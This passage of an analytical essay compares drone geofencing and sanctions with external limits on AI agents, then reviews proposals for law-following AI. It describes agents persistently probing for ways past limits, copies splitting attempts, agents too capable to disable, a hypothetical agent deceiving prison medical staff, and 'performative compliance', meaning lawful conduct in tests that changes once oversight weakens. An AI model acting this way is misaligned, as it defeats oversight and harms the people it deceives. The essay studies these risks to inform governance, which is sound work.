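Most of the pilots in the drone record seem to have been careless or uninformed, so a limit's success against them is weak evidence that it would stop determined offenders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 would-be offenders are careless and five are determined. A limit that stops 99% of the careless ones and 10% of the determined ones will stop about 95% overall. If the same limit faced AI agents that all searched persistently for a way past it, it might stop only 10%. An overall success rate from drones could therefore greatly overstate how well the same limit would work on AI agents.

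An AI agent may not closely resemble either group. It can be persistent without being hostile if it is only trying to finish the job. The most similar drone pilots are probably those who forged height permits in southern China, or those who kept restarting drones that the geofence had grounded. There is little evidence about how often these pilots succeeded.

AI agents can also make attempts much faster than drone pilots. A pilot who flies twice a day needs 500 days to make 1,000 attempts, while an agent that tries ten times a minute needs 100 minutes, and several copies could divide the attempts among them. A failure rate that is tolerable for drones may therefore be far too high for software.

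Another difference is that punishment may not work on AI agents as it does on pilots. A pilot fears being fined, losing a licence or spending a few weeks in jail. Kolt lists possible sanctions for AI agents, including deregistering them, confiscating their assets, and altering or destroying them, and gives three reasons why these might not work. Developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business. People may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. And the threat may not deter the agent, whose motives could be very different from those of a person or a company.

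Fines can still influence the operator. A loyal agent might avoid a violation to spare its operator a fine, but only if it expected someone to detect and trace the violation. Insurance could weaken the effect further. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that liability makes insured companies safer only if insurers price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. Cyber insurance, a similar business, does not seem to have improved security practices much.

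Seizure carries over to AI agents better than fines do. Taking a drone away prevents its next flight whether or not the pilot cares about the loss. Revoking an AI agent's credential has the same advantage, though other copies of the agent with their own credentials can continue.

In one respect, the drone record understates how well agents can be limited from the outside. A company can build almost everything its agent touches, whereas an aviation authority owns neither the drones nor the sky they fly in. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's observation that people design every part of cyberspace. Designers can therefore make an unwanted action difficult or impossible, as a speed bump does with speeding, instead of punishing it afterwards.

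This advantage exists only within the company's own systems. An agent that shops on the open web uses sites that its operator does not control and whose owners cannot inspect its sandbox. A person who runs an agent on a home computer also owns the sandbox, just as a pilot owns the drone.

*Navigating the black box* (Hernandez, Harris and colleagues, 2025), a review of rules for AI-equipped drones, notes that drones with identical hardware and software raise different legal and ethical questions in different uses. It suggests looking at the structure of the mission instead of how the AI reaches its decisions. The same approach helps decide where the drone evidence applies. That evidence is a poor guide to an agent that fixes bugs in a closed repository, but a much better one when the same agent works across other people's websites.

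### Agents built to follow the law

To deal with operators who misuse their own agents, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a legal requirement that agents used in high-stakes settings, above all in government, refuse illegal orders. They call such systems law-following AIs and contrast them with "AI henchmen", which serve their operators loyally and break the law whenever they expect to get away with it.

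In the United States, a prisoner can sue a human warden who deliberately keeps them from receiving prescribed medical treatment. Suppose an AI agent runs the prison instead and deceives the medical staff into withholding the treatment. The prisoner cannot sue the AI because it is not a legal person, the state may be immune, and the staff did not know they were being deceived. Because the prisoner may have no one to sue for damages, it matters a great deal whether the AI would refuse to cause the harm in the first place.

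Earlier proposals of this kind usually involved translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can read and reason about laws as written. The agents they propose would not have to obey every regulation perfectly. The most important laws to follow would be core criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules on compensating people for harm.

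In the riskiest settings, anyone wanting to use an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. The proposal thus makes an external limit, permission to deploy, depend on an internal value. It compares this to company law, under which states grant charters only for lawful purposes and directors have a duty not to make the company break the law.

They also argue that law is a more legitimate standard than values chosen by an AI company, since elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about its meaning. Kolt adds that an agent committed to the law, with what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view", would comply even when nobody was watching, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt regards it as an open question whether anyone can build such an agent.

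One legal objection is that AI agents may have no legal duties to follow. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, concedes that the law now puts duties only on persons, so telling an AI to obey the law is a bit like telling a cow to. O'Keefe proposes giving AI agents duties without rights, which Hernandez Delgado considers the most workable part of the plan. Spanish law already lets some investment funds and property owners' associations be sued or fined although they are not legal persons, and British unit trusts have a similar status.

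Hernandez Delgado is much more doubtful about the technology, and objects that O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues never show why law would be easier to instil in agents than other values. An agent might learn to look lawful during tests and behave differently once oversight weakens, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". This objection is hard to answer because O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept that current training methods are unreliable. Law does offer a clearer standard to test against, but that does not make the trained behaviour last.

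An agent that follows only the letter of the law may look for loopholes, but one that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for. Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back all the difficulty of giving an AI good values. That seems right for vague laws but overstated for precise ones, since an agent needs little moral insight to recognise that it should not forge an invoice.

Even an agent sincerely committed to obeying the law could cause harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, describes legal compliance as necessary but not sufficient, because the law does not cover many harmful acts. An agent that exceeds its employer's instructions, for example, may not be breaking any law. The law can also be unclear. Two American courts disagreed about whether Perplexity's shopping assistant had unlawfully accessed Amazon, so an assistant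 determined to obey the law would have had to guess whether that access was legal.

Too much obedience to rules could also cause harm. The workshop proceedings report a concern that agents which comply automatically would enforce rules more strictly than legislators intended, and that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues add that breaking an unjust law can be right. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*, which discusses how chatbots respond to requests for help getting round rules, concludes that chatbots need "real normative competence" beyond careful rule-following. These concerns are a reason to begin with serious crimes and abuses of government power, where an agent that refuses too readily is usually less dangerous than one that obeys its instructions.

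Some workshop participants also worried that giving duties to the agent would draw attention away from its developer. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the developer and operator liable too. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues intend their proposal to complement that liability.

Hernandez Delgado does not reject law-following AI. The paper recommends a benchmark to catch agents that obey the law only in some contexts, and training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model represents itself. It also calls for monitoring after deployment and restrictions on what the agent can do. An agent built to follow the law would therefore still work within external limits, at least until someone finds a better way to tell whether its obedience is real.
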